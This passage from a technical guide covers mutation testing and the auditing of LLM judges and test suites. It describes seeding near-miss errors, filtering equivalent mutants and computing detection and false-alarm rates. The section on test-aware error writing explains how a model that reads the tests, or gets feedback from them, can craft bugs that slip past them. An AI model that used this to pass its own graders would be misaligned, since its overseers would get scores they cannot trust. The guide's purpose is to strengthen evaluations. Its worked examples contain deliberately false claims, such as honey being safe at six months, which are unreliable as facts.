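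Real bugs can also serve as examples for the LLM. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe SMART, a tool that searches 130,000 past bug fixes for code similar to the program it will alter. In one case, it found a bug in which a programmer had confused rows with columns. Given this example, the model changed a request for the number of rows in a dataset to one for the number of columns. The mutant compiles and looks like a mistake a person might make, but no rule for changing operators or constants would produce it.

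SMART had a real-bug detection rate of 92.6%, compared with 57.9% for the earlier prompt, which always uses the same six examples. Most of the models in this comparison were small. SMART also splits the code into chunks and gives the model extra training on realistic mutants, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to better examples.

No comparable study has used hundreds of real errors in text. The results for code and checklists are still compatible, because they concern different steps. LLMs are good at inserting an error into a particular program or answer, but the idea for the error seems to be better when it comes from a real mistake. An auditor with a log of bad outputs can take the error classes from the log and have an LLM write new examples of each. These examples need checking, because GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the errors for Doddapaneni and colleagues, sometimes explained an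 error that it had not put into the answer.

### Whether the error-writer sees the tests

An error-writer who has read the tests can target what they don't check. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, measured how much this helps. They gave five LLMs the correct solutions to 542 short Python problems from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks and asked for one subtle bug in each. In the test-blind condition, the model saw only the problem and the solution. In the test-aware condition, it also saw the benchmark's own tests, which average about eight per problem in HumanEval and three in MBPP. The test-aware prompt told the model to find something the tests didn't check, plan a small change there, and work through every test to make sure the changed program still passed.

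To confirm that a surviving mutant was really wrong, Kiele and colleagues ran it against EvalPlus, a much larger set of tests for the same problems. An attempt succeeded if the mutant passed all the original tests and failed at least one of the larger set. These are the success rates for three of the models:

| | HumanEval, blind | HumanEval, aware | MBPP, blind | MBPP, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
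| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.2% | 87.8% | 23.0% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 11.6% | 81.1% | 22.2% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.5% | 31.7% | 9.5% | 38.9% |

The rule-based tool mutmut, which also does not look at the tests, succeeded with 4.4% of its mutants on HumanEval and 5.7% on MBPP.

The bugs that models wrote after seeing the tests were not noticeably subtler. In both conditions, a typical successful mutant failed about 10% to 30% of the larger test set. Seeing the tests helped the models place errors the tests didn't cover, rather than write errors that were harder to notice in general.

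Some of the errors also escaped the larger test set. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 65 such mutants in the test-aware condition, and one of the researchers read them all and judged 49 to be real bugs. One of the affected problems asks how many times a string occurs in a longer one, and neither test set includes a search for an empty string.

Test-aware writing, where the model sees the tests before writing errors, is the better way to find gaps, but it makes the detection rate useless as an estimate of how often the suite misses ordinary errors. On HumanEval, the original tests caught 143 of the 163 confirmed bugs (88%) that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote without seeing them, but only 4 of the 148 (3%) it wrote after seeing them. The tests and solutions were the same both times, so the second figure mainly measures how good the model is at finding gaps.

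The 88% detection rate also applies only to the kind of bug Gemini 3.1 Pro writes when asked for a subtle one. Models may make different mistakes when they are trying to solve the problem.

Test results can reveal as much as the tests themselves. In a follow-up experiment, a model whose mutant failed could try up to twice more after learning which test had caught it. With these retries, Gemini 3.1 Pro's test-blind success rate on HumanEval rose from 12.2% to 83.5%. An auditor who keeps revising errors until they get past the grader is using the same kind of feedback, even without reading the grader's instructions.

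One result seems to conflict with these. When Wang, Chen and colleagues added unit tests to their prompt, real-bug detection fell slightly, from 85.0% to 83.9% for GPT-4o and from 85.5% to 84.7% for DeepSeek-V3. Kiele and colleagues suggest this happened because the prompt supplied the tests without telling the model to write bugs that would pass them. The two studies also used different measures. Wang, Chen and colleagues counted mutants that fail in the same way as real bugs, and avoiding a test does not in itself make a bug more realistic.

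Kiele and colleagues studied short, self-contained functions with few tests. They did not vary the quality of the tests or study LLM judges or checklists. The reasoning should still apply, since someone who has read the checklist item "states the notice period" knows that a wrong notice period will satisfy it. It makes sense to keep a blind set of errors for estimating the detection rate and an aware set for finding gaps, and never to combine their scores. If one person writes both, the blind set has to come first.

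### How to write a near-miss error

The following steps work for a person or for an LLM following instructions:

1. Pick a claim that the task depends on.
2. Change one thing.
3. Carry the change through the rest of the answer, or leave it inconsistent on purpose.
4. Keep the length and style of the original.
5. Record the place, class and severity of the error.

A seeded error should alter a claim that a user would act on, because a grader may be right to overlook a trivial slip. In a contract summary, for example, the notice period matters more than the spelling of the landlord's street. The grader must also be able to detect the error from the text itself, a source document, a reference answer or general knowledge.

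If only one error is added to an answer, the auditor knows which error lowered the mark. If an answer contains both a wrong date and a wrong name, a grader that detects only the wrong name gets credit for catching both. Delcourt and colleagues also put only one defect in each diagram, though they acknowledge that real diagrams often have several that interact.

"One thing" means one mistake, which may take several edits. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a web program should show a results page after the user submits a form, but the mutant shows the empty form again. The operator changed the page name in both the code and the sentence explaining the code, so the answer is wrong but internally consistent.

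Another of their mutants is deliberately inconsistent. The original answer estimates how many words people speak each day, and includes the step 130 × 60 = 7,800. The mutant replaces 7,800 with 78,000 throughout but keeps the original final estimate of 47 trillion, which no longer follows. It tests whether a grader checks the working or only the conclusion.

A seeded error can be too easy to catch if it accidentally contradicts another part of the run. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount, but the final reply, which was left unchanged from the correct run, still stated the right amount. A judge reading the steps could notice the mismatch without checking which refund the rules allowed. When Mohammadi ran a real agent on the same kind of task, its reply stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 cases.

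A change in length or style may affect a judge's score even if the judge misses the error. If every altered answer is a sentence shorter than its original, a judge that scores longer answers higher will appear to detect errors. An auditor who deletes a warning can avoid this by replacing it with a true but unimportant sentence of similar length.

The record should include the original wording, the new wording and a sentence on why the new wording is wrong. It is best to decide severity before running the grader, because afterwards it is tempting to call every error the grader missed minor. One workable rule rates an error high if acting on it could cause injury or serious loss, medium if it would lead to a wrong decision, and low if it would only annoy. It also helps to note whether the grader can see the error at all, as Mohammadi did for each fault.

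### Three worked examples

A short factual answer responds to the question of when a baby can have honey:

> Honey isn't safe before 12 months because it can contain bacteria that cause botulism in young babies. After that, it is safe for most children.

The age is the claim a parent would act on. The altered copy reads "Not before 6 months" and, to match, "After six months, it is safe for most children." A grader needs either knowledge of the correct age or a reference answer to catch this error. If the auditor changes only the first sentence, the answer contradicts itself, and a careful reader could see that something is wrong without knowing anything about honey. The two versions test different abilities, so an audit might include both as separate mutants.

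The calculation asks what fuel will cost for a 350 km trip in a car that uses 6 litres per 100 km, at £1.50 a litre:

> The car uses 3.5 × 6 = 21 litres. At £1.50 a litre, that costs £31.50.

The altered copy gives 3.5 × 6 as 24 litres instead of 21 but keeps the correct total of £31.50. A grader that compares only the final answer with an answer key will pass it, so the altered copy is a fair test only if the grader is supposed to check the working. Carrying the mistake through would change the total to £36, which the same grader would catch.

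The instruction-following task asks for three sentences that decline a meeting on Thursday and suggest another time, without giving a reason:

> Thank you for the invitation. I'm afraid I can't make it on Thursday. Would Monday at 10 suit you instead?

The altered copy replaces the second sentence with "I'm afraid I'm at the dentist on Thursday." The message is still polite, has three sentences and suggests another time, but it now gives a reason. The new sentence has as many words as the old one, and nothing else in the message needs to change.

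The auditor's records for the three altered copies might look like this:

| Answer | Place | Class | Carried through? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey | Age in the first and last sentences | Wrong value | Yes | High |
| Fuel | Number of litres | Invalid step with right answer | No, on purpose | Medium |
| Meeting | Second sentence | Dropped condition | Nothing to carry | Low |

### Classes of near-miss error

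These six classes are a reasonable starting list for factual and advisory answers:

| Class | Correct | With the error | What the grader has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "Either side can end the lease with 30 days' notice." | "... with 90 days' notice." | Compare the figure with the lease |
| Swapped entity | "The landlord pays for repairs to the boiler." | "The tenant pays ..." | Check who does what |
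| Dropped condition | "You get the deposit back if you leave the flat undamaged." | "You get the deposit back when you leave the flat." | Notice a missing limit |
| Invalid step with right answer | "3.5 × 6 = 21 litres, which costs £31.50." | "3.5 × 6 = 24 litres, which costs £31.50." | Check the working |
| Omitted warning | "Bleach removes the mould. Never mix it with other cleaners." | "Bleach removes the mould. Leave it on for a few minutes." | Know what the answer should have included |
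| Overstated certainty | "The trial suggests that the drug may shorten colds." | "The trial shows that the drug shortens colds." | Compare the claim with the evidence |

Dropped conditions and omitted warnings should make up a good share of any set, because the text they leave behind contains nothing false in itself. Delcourt and colleagues found that omissions were harder to detect than any other kind of defect they seeded. Their judges caught 62% to 73% of the missing elements, depending on the type of element, and at least 76% of each kind of addition or reversal.

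The right mix of errors also depends on the task. When Yang and colleagues had an LLM choose which of their operators suited each task, 70% of its choices for programming tasks were logic errors. For instruction-following tasks, nearly half were misreadings of the request, and another 22% made the answer incomplete. An auditor with a log of real failures can count how often each class occurs and seed errors in similar proportions. Rare classes with serious consequences, such as missing safety warnings, need extra examples, because one or two are too few to show whether the grader catches them.

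## Removing seeded changes that are not errors

Some seeded changes are harmless. An LLM asked to put an error into a contract summary may only reword a sentence, and a rule that swaps one comparison for another may not change a program's behaviour. A grader that accepts such a change is right, but it will be counted as missing an error unless someone first removes the change from the audit.

### Equivalent mutants in code

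Here is another version of the library's fee function:

```
def late_fee(days):
    fee = 0
    if days > 30:
        fee = 5
    else:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

Changing the first `fee = 0` to `fee = 1` produces an equivalent mutant, which no test can detect, because the function always replaces that value before using it.

In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) inspected 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects by hand and found 215 equivalent ones, which they sorted by cause. In 2% of these, the altered code could never run. In 67%, it ran but had no effect. For example, a loop that counts up to the length of a string one step at a time stops at the same point whether it checks for "not equal to" or "less than". In the other 31%, the altered code had an effect that never reached the output, as with the unused `fee = 1`.

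Even in code, equivalence depends on what counts as behaviour. A mutant might return the right answer but take ten times as long. Kushigian and colleagues ignored speed and called a mutant equivalent if no test could tell it from the original using only what the program exposes to other code. A team auditing performance tests would need a definition that includes speed.

No general procedure can settle every case. Suppose a function runs some other program, P, and then returns 0, while its mutant returns 1:

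```
def check():
    run(P)
    return 0    # mutant: return 1
```

If P eventually stops, the two versions return different values. If P runs forever, neither version returns anything, so they are equivalent. A procedure that recognised every equivalent mutant could therefore tell whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2018) cites work from 1982 for this limit on recognising equivalent mutants. The limit rules out a perfect filter, but a filter can still be right about many mutants.

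### How equivalent mutants affect the score

Suppose a suite detects 70 of 100 mutants. If all 30 survivors are real errors, the detection rate is 70%. If 20 of them are equivalent, only 80 mutants were errors, and the rate is 70 ÷ 80 = 87.5%.

Even a small share of equivalent mutants can matter, because tests never detect them and so they all end up among the survivors. Kushigian and colleagues give an example in which 5% of the mutants are equivalent and the tests detect 80% of all mutants. The survivors are the other 20%, so a quarter of them are equivalent. A developer who reads through the survivors looking for gaps in the tests would spend a quarter of the time on equivalent mutants.

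Estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. In the seven Java projects, the median was 2.97%. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%. The choice of operators explains some of the variation. One older operator replaces a number with its absolute value, which has no effect if the number is never negative. *Trivial Compiler Equivalence* (Papadakis, Jia and colleagues, 2015) found that at least 24% of the mutants from this operator were equivalent, compared with about 1% of those made by deleting a statement.

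LLMs also write many harmless mutants. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, inspected 381 LLM-written mutants that the existing tests had missed, and found that 36% were equivalent. This figure is not comparable with the 2.97% above, which is a share of all mutants, not just those the tests missed.

Some researchers leave equivalent mutants in the score. Wang and colleagues, who built the mutation tool SMART, do this because nobody can identify them all and they are usually a tiny share of the total. This is reasonable for a rough comparison. If 3% of mutants are equivalent and a suite detects 70% of all mutants, its true detection rate is 72%. But the approximation gets less useful as suites improve. If a suite detects 95% of mutants and another 4% are equivalent, its true detection rate is 99%, and four out of every five undetected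 mutants do not reveal gaps in the suite.

### Filters for code

The filter that takes the least compute compares the original code with the mutant after removing whatever cannot affect behaviour. A parser can turn code into a syntax tree, which records its structure but not its spacing or comments. If the two trees match, the mutant is equivalent. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison like this before asking an LLM about the remaining mutants. Simple checks of this kind would have removed many mutants at Meta. A quarter of the 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests were identical to the original code, and in 93 of the 381 that Foster and colleagues inspected by hand, the LLM had only added a comment.

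Compiling the original and the mutant can show that the unused `fee = 1` does not affect the result. Their syntax trees differ because they contain different numbers, but an optimising compiler removes steps that cannot affect the result, such as storing a value that the program never reads, so the two versions may compile to identical machine code. Papadakis and colleagues compiled 129,161 mutants of six C programs and compared each with the original. This took about three seconds per mutant and showed that 7.4% were equivalent.

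Other researchers had already found 990 equivalent mutants by hand in 18 programs, which made it possible to estimate how many the method missed. The method identified 30% of these mutants, but only 10% with the compiler's optimisation turned off.

The method works less well in Java, whose standard compiler does little optimisation. Kushigian and colleagues found that it identified 3% of the equivalent mutants in their hand-checked sample, or 5% with a separate optimiser. Their ten rules for common patterns, such as a starting value that the program never reads, identified 29%. The rules screened 1.2 million mutants in just over an hour, while compiling, optimising and comparing the same mutants took 2,938 hours of computing.

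These techniques miss most equivalent mutants, but they rarely discard a real error. Programs with identical machine code behave identically. The ten rules depend on only one assumption that might fail: that the rest of a method for comparing objects is written correctly.

Comparing compiled code also reveals duplicates, which are mutants that match each other. Papadakis and colleagues could discard 21% of their mutants as duplicates. Duplicates give some errors extra weight. If a suite detects 5 of 10 distinct errors, its detection rate is 50%, but adding five copies of one detected error raises it to 10 out of 15, or 67%. An LLM also creates duplicates in prose when it writes the same wrong date into an answer in several different wordings.

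#### Asking a language model

*Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Tian, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLMs can classify mutants directly. It used 3,302 labelled Java mutants, half for training and half for testing. The test half had 249 equivalent mutants and 1,401 real changes. Its reported averages imply that the best model, a small code model called UniXCoder, found 160 of the equivalent mutants and wrongly discarded 9 real changes. GPT-4, which was only prompted, not trained on the task, found 23 and wrongly discarded 24, so more than half of the mutants it discarded were real changes.

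GPT-4 is an old model, and it was instructed to answer only "yes" or "no". A current model that can reason before answering would probably do much better. Shu and colleagues added C programs and three more models, and prompting alone again did worse than training. They also report a very low score for comparing compiled code, but they counted every pair that failed to compile as a wrong answer, so the score is a poor measure of how the method does on code that compiles.

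UniXCoder's result may not carry over to a new project. Its training and test mutants came from the same 19 programs, and 15% of the test mutants were equivalent. If only 3% were equivalent, a set of 1,000 would contain 30. At the same error rates, the model would find 19 of them and wrongly discard 6 real changes, so about a quarter of its discards would be mistakes.

Here are the methods side by side:

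| Method | Study | Share of equivalent mutants found | Share of discards that were real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled code, C | Papadakis and colleagues | 30% | 0% by design |
| Compiled code, Java | Kushigian and colleagues | 3% to 5% | 0% by design |
| Ten pattern rules, Java | Kushigian and colleagues | 29% | Near 0% by design |
| Classifier using features of the code | Titcheu Chekam and colleagues | 35% | 5% |
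| Trained UniXCoder | Tian and colleagues | 64% | 5% |
| Prompted GPT-4 | Tian and colleagues | 9% | 51% |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 70B | Foster and colleagues | 47% | 21% |
| The same, after removing added comments and exact copies | Foster and colleagues | 96% | 5% |

The strong result in the last row includes the exact copies and comment-only changes, which a simple text comparison finds without an LLM. Foster and colleagues attribute the result to most mutants being obviously different from the original or obviously the same, rather than to the LLM's skill at judging equivalence.

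People are slow, and they make mistakes too. Kushigian and colleagues spent over 160 hours on their sample, an average of five minutes per mutant. Papadakis and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which testers classified 25 equivalent mutants and 25 real changes. The testers were right about 80% of the time, mistook an equivalent mutant for a real change in 12% of cases, and did the reverse in 8%.

#### How a faulty filter biases the score

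The two kinds of mistake push the detection rate in opposite directions. Take the suite that detected 70 of 100 mutants, and suppose that 20 of the 30 survivors are equivalent:

| What the filter removes | Calculation | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |
| 6 of the 20 equivalent mutants | 70 ÷ 94 | 74% |
| All 20 equivalent mutants | 70 ÷ 80 | 87.5% (correct) |
| All 20, plus 5 of the 10 real errors that survived | 70 ÷ 75 | 93% |

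A filter that fails to remove equivalent mutants (seeded changes that don't affect the program's behavior) makes the suite look worse than it is. A filter that removes real errors the suite missed makes the suite look better than it is, which is more dangerous because it also hides the suite's gaps. Filtering by comparing compiled code can only lead to the first mistake, while filtering with an LLM can lead to both.

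It therefore makes sense to compare syntax trees and compiled code first and use an LLM only on the surviving mutants that those comparisons don't resolve. The LLM can also suggest an input for which the two versions should behave differently, which is more useful than a yes or no because the auditor can run both versions on it. If the outputs differ, the mutant is not equivalent, whatever the LLM's reasoning was, but if they match, the mutant could still be either equivalent or not.

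### When a change to prose is an error

Prose has no machine code to compare, and almost any rewording changes something. A seeded change is not an error if the altered answer still meets the task's requirements as well as the original did.

The same edit can be harmless in one task and an error in another. For example, replacing "30 days' notice" with "one month's notice" is a fair paraphrase in a general explanation of how leases work. In a summary that a tenant will use to choose a moving date, it is an error, because a month can last from 28 to 31 days. An auditor therefore cannot use one list of harmless substitutions for every task.

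Four kinds of change do not belong among the seeded errors:

| Kind | Original | Altered | Reason to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Either side can end the lease with 30 days' notice." | "The landlord or the tenant can end the lease by giving 30 days' notice." | The meaning is the same |
| Different right answer | "Would Monday at 10 suit you instead?" | "Would Tuesday at 2 suit you instead?" | The task allowed any other day |
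| Error too small to matter | "The fuel will cost £31.50." | "The fuel will cost £31.40." | Nobody would plan the trip differently |
| Error outside the suite's purpose | "The rent is £900 a month." | "The rent is £950 a month." | This suite is meant to check only tone and layout |

Paraphrases and different right answers are still useful. The auditor can move them to the set of harmless edits, which measures false alarms.

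When a task comes with a reference answer, a checker can easily mistake a different correct answer for an error. For example, "Tuesday at 2" doesn't match a reference that says "Monday at 10", but the task never asked for Monday. The checker should compare the change with the task and use the reference only as one example of a good answer.

Before running the grader, the auditor should set a threshold below which an error is too small to matter. A ten-pence error matters on an invoice but not to someone planning a trip. Changes below the threshold do not belong among the harmless edits either, since a strict grader could reasonably deduct a mark for them.

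A wrong rent is a serious mistake, so an auditor who removes it from the score of a tone-and-layout suite should check that another suite covers it. The auditor should also take the suite's purpose from a statement of what it is for, not from its checklist. Otherwise any error missing from the checklist would count as outside the suite's purpose, and no audit could find gaps in the checklist. If the suite is meant to check whether contract summaries are accurate, a wrong governing law is within its purpose even if no checklist item mentions it.

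### A procedure for checking changes

The error-writer's note should explain why the new wording is wrong by naming the requirement it breaks and the evidence. A note might read, "The summary must give the notice period, which clause 12 of the lease sets at 30 days, not 90." If nobody can write such a note, the change is not a usable error.

A verifier, either a person or an LLM, then checks the change without knowing whether the grader caught it. Otherwise the grader's verdict could influence the verifier's, especially when a change is borderline. The verifier should see the task, any source document, and both versions in random order, and say which requirements each version breaks. A verifier who doesn't know which version is the original is more likely to notice if the original also has a mistake.

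The verifier should not see the writer's explanation before answering. At Meta, some harmless mutants had comments describing a bug that the code did not contain, and Foster and colleagues warn that these comments can easily mislead the LLM that checks for equivalence. Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and checked the mutants.

With reliable unit tests, only the changes that pass every test need checking, because a test that passes on the original and fails on the changed version shows that the two behave differently. With an LLM judge, the verifier should also check the changes that the judge marked down, since judges sometimes penalise harmless edits. Suppose a judge marks down 70 of 100 changes, and the verifier finds that 20 of the other 30 are harmless. The detection rate appears to be 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. But if 30 of the 70 were also harmless, the judge detected only 40 of 50 real errors,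 or 80%, and raised 30 false alarms.

If the writer and the verifier disagree, an expert in the subject should decide. Kushigian and colleagues settled uncertain cases by discussion, which they needed for about 2% of their mutants. Changes to prose will probably need discussion more often, since even Delcourt and colleagues' class diagrams included borderline cases.

The auditor should report how many changes they rejected and why. For example, they might reject 30 of 200 changes because 14 were paraphrases, 6 were different but correct answers, 7 were errors too small to matter and 3 were outside the suite's purpose. Many paraphrases would suggest that the error-writer needs better instructions. The breakdown also lets readers who disagree with a decision recalculate the score. If the suite detected 119 of the remaining 170 errors, its detection rate is 70%. If it missed all seven small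 errors, a reader who thinks they should count would get 119 out of 177, or 67%.

### Changes that never reach the output

When an auditor damages a prompt instead of editing an answer, some of the damaged prompts, or mutants, may leave the output unchanged. *muteval* calls these mutants inert. In its example run, excluding the 11 inert mutants raised the detection rate from 33% (7 of 21) to 70% (7 of 10).

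An inert mutant had no effect on the tasks in the suite, but it is equivalent only if no test can detect it.

Before discarding an inert mutant, the auditor can add a task where the damaged instruction should matter and run the mutant again. If the instruction was to say "I don't know" when appropriate, the task would be a question the documents do not answer. If the output now gets worse, the suite was missing a task. If the output does not get worse on several such tasks, the model probably behaves the same way without the instruction, and the auditor can treat the mutant as equivalent for that model. Until the auditor has run these tasks, it is best to report both rates. The 33% reflects the tasks and the graders together, while the 70% reflects only the graders' performance when there was something to detect.

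It is harder to tell whether an output has changed when a model writes free text, because two runs of the same undamaged system may use different words. *muteval* lets the auditor compare only the part that matters, such as the label a classifier assigns, and run the undamaged system several times to see how much its wording normally varies. If a grader rejects an output that the undamaged system also produces, the tool counts this as noise, not a detection.

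### Whether an LLM verifier hides the worst misses

Using an LLM to check whether seeded changes are real errors could defeat the purpose of the audit. If the verifier has the same weaknesses as the LLM judge, it will mistake an error for a harmless change for the same reason that the judge missed it. The audit will then discard the errors that would have revealed the most about the judge. Suppose a judge detects 70 of 100 real errors, and the verifier wrongly discards 15 of the 30 that the judge missed. The measured detection rate rises from 70% to 82% (70 out of 85), although the judge is no better.

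This is a serious objection, but it applies to some errors more than others. The verifier's task is easier than the judge's because the verifier can see what changed between the two versions. A judge may overlook a wrong notice period in a long summary, while a verifier shown "30 days" and "90 days" side by side only has to check the lease. The verifier therefore need not repeat mistakes that the judge makes through inattention.

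Seeing both versions of an answer does not help a verifier when its mistake comes from missing or wrong knowledge. A model that treats honey as safe for babies from six months will accept the altered answer when acting as a judge and dismiss the error when acting as a verifier. Giving the verifier a reliable source might help, as might using a model from another developer, though different models can share the same misconception.

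None of the studies above measured how often an LLM verifier and an LLM judge overlook the same errors. Tian and colleagues show that a verifier can be bad enough to make the problem serious, since more than half of the mutants GPT-4 would have discarded were real changes. The comments at Meta could cause the opposite mistake, where the verifier keeps a harmless change because it is described as a bug, which would make the judge look worse than it is.

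The remedy is to have an expert check the changes the LLM discards. In a small audit, the expert can check every discarded change, so the LLM never removes anything on its own. In a large audit, the expert can check a sample and use the results to correct the score.

For example, suppose a judge marks down 700 of 1,000 seeded changes. The verifier discards 150, of which the judge had missed 140 and marked down 10. The detection rate is then 690 ÷ 850 = 81%. An expert checks 50 of the 140 and finds that 20 are real errors, which suggests that about 56 of the 140 are. The expert also checks all 10 of the others and finds 2 real errors. Restoring these gives

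(690 + 2) ÷ (850 + 56 + 2) = 692 ÷ 908 = 76%

The auditor needs to sample the discarded changes that the suite missed separately from those it detected, because restoring a missed error lowers the detection rate and restoring a detected one raises it slightly. The expert should not know which group a change came from, or which changes the LLM discarded. Mixing in some changes that the LLM kept makes this possible, and also shows how many harmless edits are still in the set.

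The 20 real errors are more useful than the correction to the score, because each is a mistake that two LLMs failed to recognise. The auditor should put them back into the set and examine what they have in common. If no expert is available, the auditor can report the rate both with and without the discarded changes, which in this example gives 70% and 81%.

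## Scoring an audit

With the unusable changes gone, the auditor has a set of confirmed errors and a set of harmless edits, and can run the suite on both. What counts as detection depends on the grader:

| Grader | The error counts as detected if |
|---|---|
| Unit tests | at least one test passes on the original and fails on the altered version |
| Judge or checklist with a pass mark | the original passes and the altered version fails, in most runs |
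| Judge that gives a score | the average score drops by at least a set threshold |
| Judge that compares two outputs | the original wins, whichever version comes first |

If a judge compares the original output with the version containing the seeded error, each pair should be judged in both orders, because judges may favour the answer in a particular position. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that on 21 of 29 questions GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer. Some of that may be self-preference, since GPT-4o-mini had written those answers. A judge that always picks the first answer will appear to detect about half the errors if the auditor shuffles the order, but none if it has to prefer the original in both orders. Comparing two versions is also easier than grading one alone, so a judge's detection rate on comparisons is weak evidence of how many errors it would catch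 when grading single outputs.

### How large a drop counts

Even current judges change their verdicts when they grade the same work again. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-ups to published papers, two judges each graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 57.7%. Opus 5.5 was more consistent on single checklist items, but a submission had to meet every relevant item to pass a stage, so one changed rating could change the grade. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on the last two of the three stages because it never let a submission past the second.

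A drop from 9 out of 10 for an answer to 8 for a copy with a seeded error means little if the same judge sometimes gives the original an 8. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, both now old models, score each answer 50 times. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. An audit compares two scores, and the difference between them varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85.

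If that variation is roughly normal, an unchanged answer would lose at least one point on regrading about 12% of the time, and at least two points about 1% of the time. A one-point threshold is therefore too low for single gradings. Averaging four gradings of each version halves the variation. A one-point threshold then gives a false result about 1% of the time.

Yagubyan's answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, leaving little room for scores to vary upwards, so other suites may be noisier. The auditor can measure the noise by grading each original several times, then choose a threshold that the difference between two gradings of the same original rarely exceeds. A threshold on the total score can also be too high to detect one failed checklist item, so Yang and colleagues accept either a drop of 8 points in 100 overall or a drop of 2 points in 4 on a single item.

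For pass/fail verdicts and comparisons, a majority vote replaces averaging, and an odd number of votes avoids ties. When Yagubyan's judges chose between two good answers, 13.6% of their choices differed from the same judge's most common choice. A single vote matched the majority of 50 about 87% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and 11 votes to 95%, but the least stable half of the questions needed 15 votes to reach 90%. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero cut the disagreement to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

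Majority voting over repeated gradings removes noise but doesn't help a judge detect an error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, states that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". If a judge catches a certain error in 30% of single gradings, a majority of three catches it 22% of the time and a majority of 11 only 8%.

The audit should therefore use as many votes as the suite uses in normal operation. If the suite grades each output once, the auditor should report the share of single gradings that catch the error. The auditor should also avoid regrading only the misses. If each apparent miss gets three more gradings and the majority decides, the error with a 30% chance of detection ends up with a 45% chance.

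### False alarms

A judge that ignores the answers and marks down half of them at random will detect about 60 of 120 seeded errors. It will also mark down about 30 of 60 harmless edits. Without that second figure, its 50% detection rate could be mistaken for modest ability.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the two rates can be. Five LLM judges checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements and a set of reviews. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and in each of those cases one of the reviews revealed the problem. The judges rejected 99% to 100% of the faulty recommendations, and 98% of those rejections named the broken requirement, so they were not lucky guesses.

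When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the same judges also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations. The share rose to 60% when a recommendation came with a long description of the checks behind it. Qwen3-Next-80B was the worst, rising from 58% to 96%. It rejected nearly everything, so its detection rate did not reveal these false rejections.

The false alarms also revealed a problem with the judges' input. In about 60% of them, the judge reported that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Naming the restaurant beside each review eliminated these reports and cut Qwen3-Next-80B's false alarm rate from 96% to 65%.

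The harmless edits need the same detection rule as the seeded errors. If a two-point drop counts as a detection, a two-point drop on a paraphrase counts as a false alarm. The harmless edits should also resemble the errors in everything except correctness. If the errors rewrite whole sentences and the harmless edits change one word, a judge that penalizes large rewrites will seem to detect errors. *BIOME-Bench* (2025), a biology benchmark, makes both kinds of edit from the same reference answer. It paraphrases the answer for the harmless version and swaps key entities or relationships for the incorrect one.

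### A worked example

A judge that detects 78 of 120 confirmed errors and penalises 9 of 60 harmless edits has a detection rate of 65% and a false alarm rate of 15%.

Both rates come from samples, so they need intervals. For a rate *p* measured on *n* items, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives 56% to 73% for the detection rate and 8% to 26% for the false alarm rate. The second interval is wide because it is based on only 60 harmless edits. The more familiar interval, *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives almost the same result for 78 of 120, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. For instance, if a judge detects 20 out of 20 errors, that interval runs from 100% to 100%.

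The simplest way to combine the two rates is to subtract one from the other, which gives 65% − 15% = 50 percentage points. Statisticians call this Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing LLM judges because it is zero for random guessing and does not depend on the proportion of good and bad outputs in the test set. Because accuracy varies with that proportion, a judge that penalised everything here would score 120 of the 180 items correctly (67%), even though it could not tell an error from a paraphrase. The judge in this example scores 129 correctly (72%).

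Collot and colleagues give an example from a safety evaluation in which 8.3% of the outputs broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations with a 15% false alarm rate, and another caught 57% with an 8% false alarm rate. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% to 85%) because most outputs were fine, but the first has a higher Youden's J (0.61 to 0.49).

J gives the two rates equal weight, so a higher J is not always what a team wants. A team that screens medical advice may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that, for their own judges and a batch split evenly between good and faulty recommendations, the long account of checks prevented one miss for every 15 or so false alarms it added. It was therefore worth having only if a miss did at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

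#### Separating ability from strictness

A judge can detect more errors either by telling good work from bad more reliably or by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. It assumes that every output gives the judge some amount of evidence of an error, and that the judge rejects the output when the evidence passes a certain level. The amount varies between outputs but is higher on average for those with errors.

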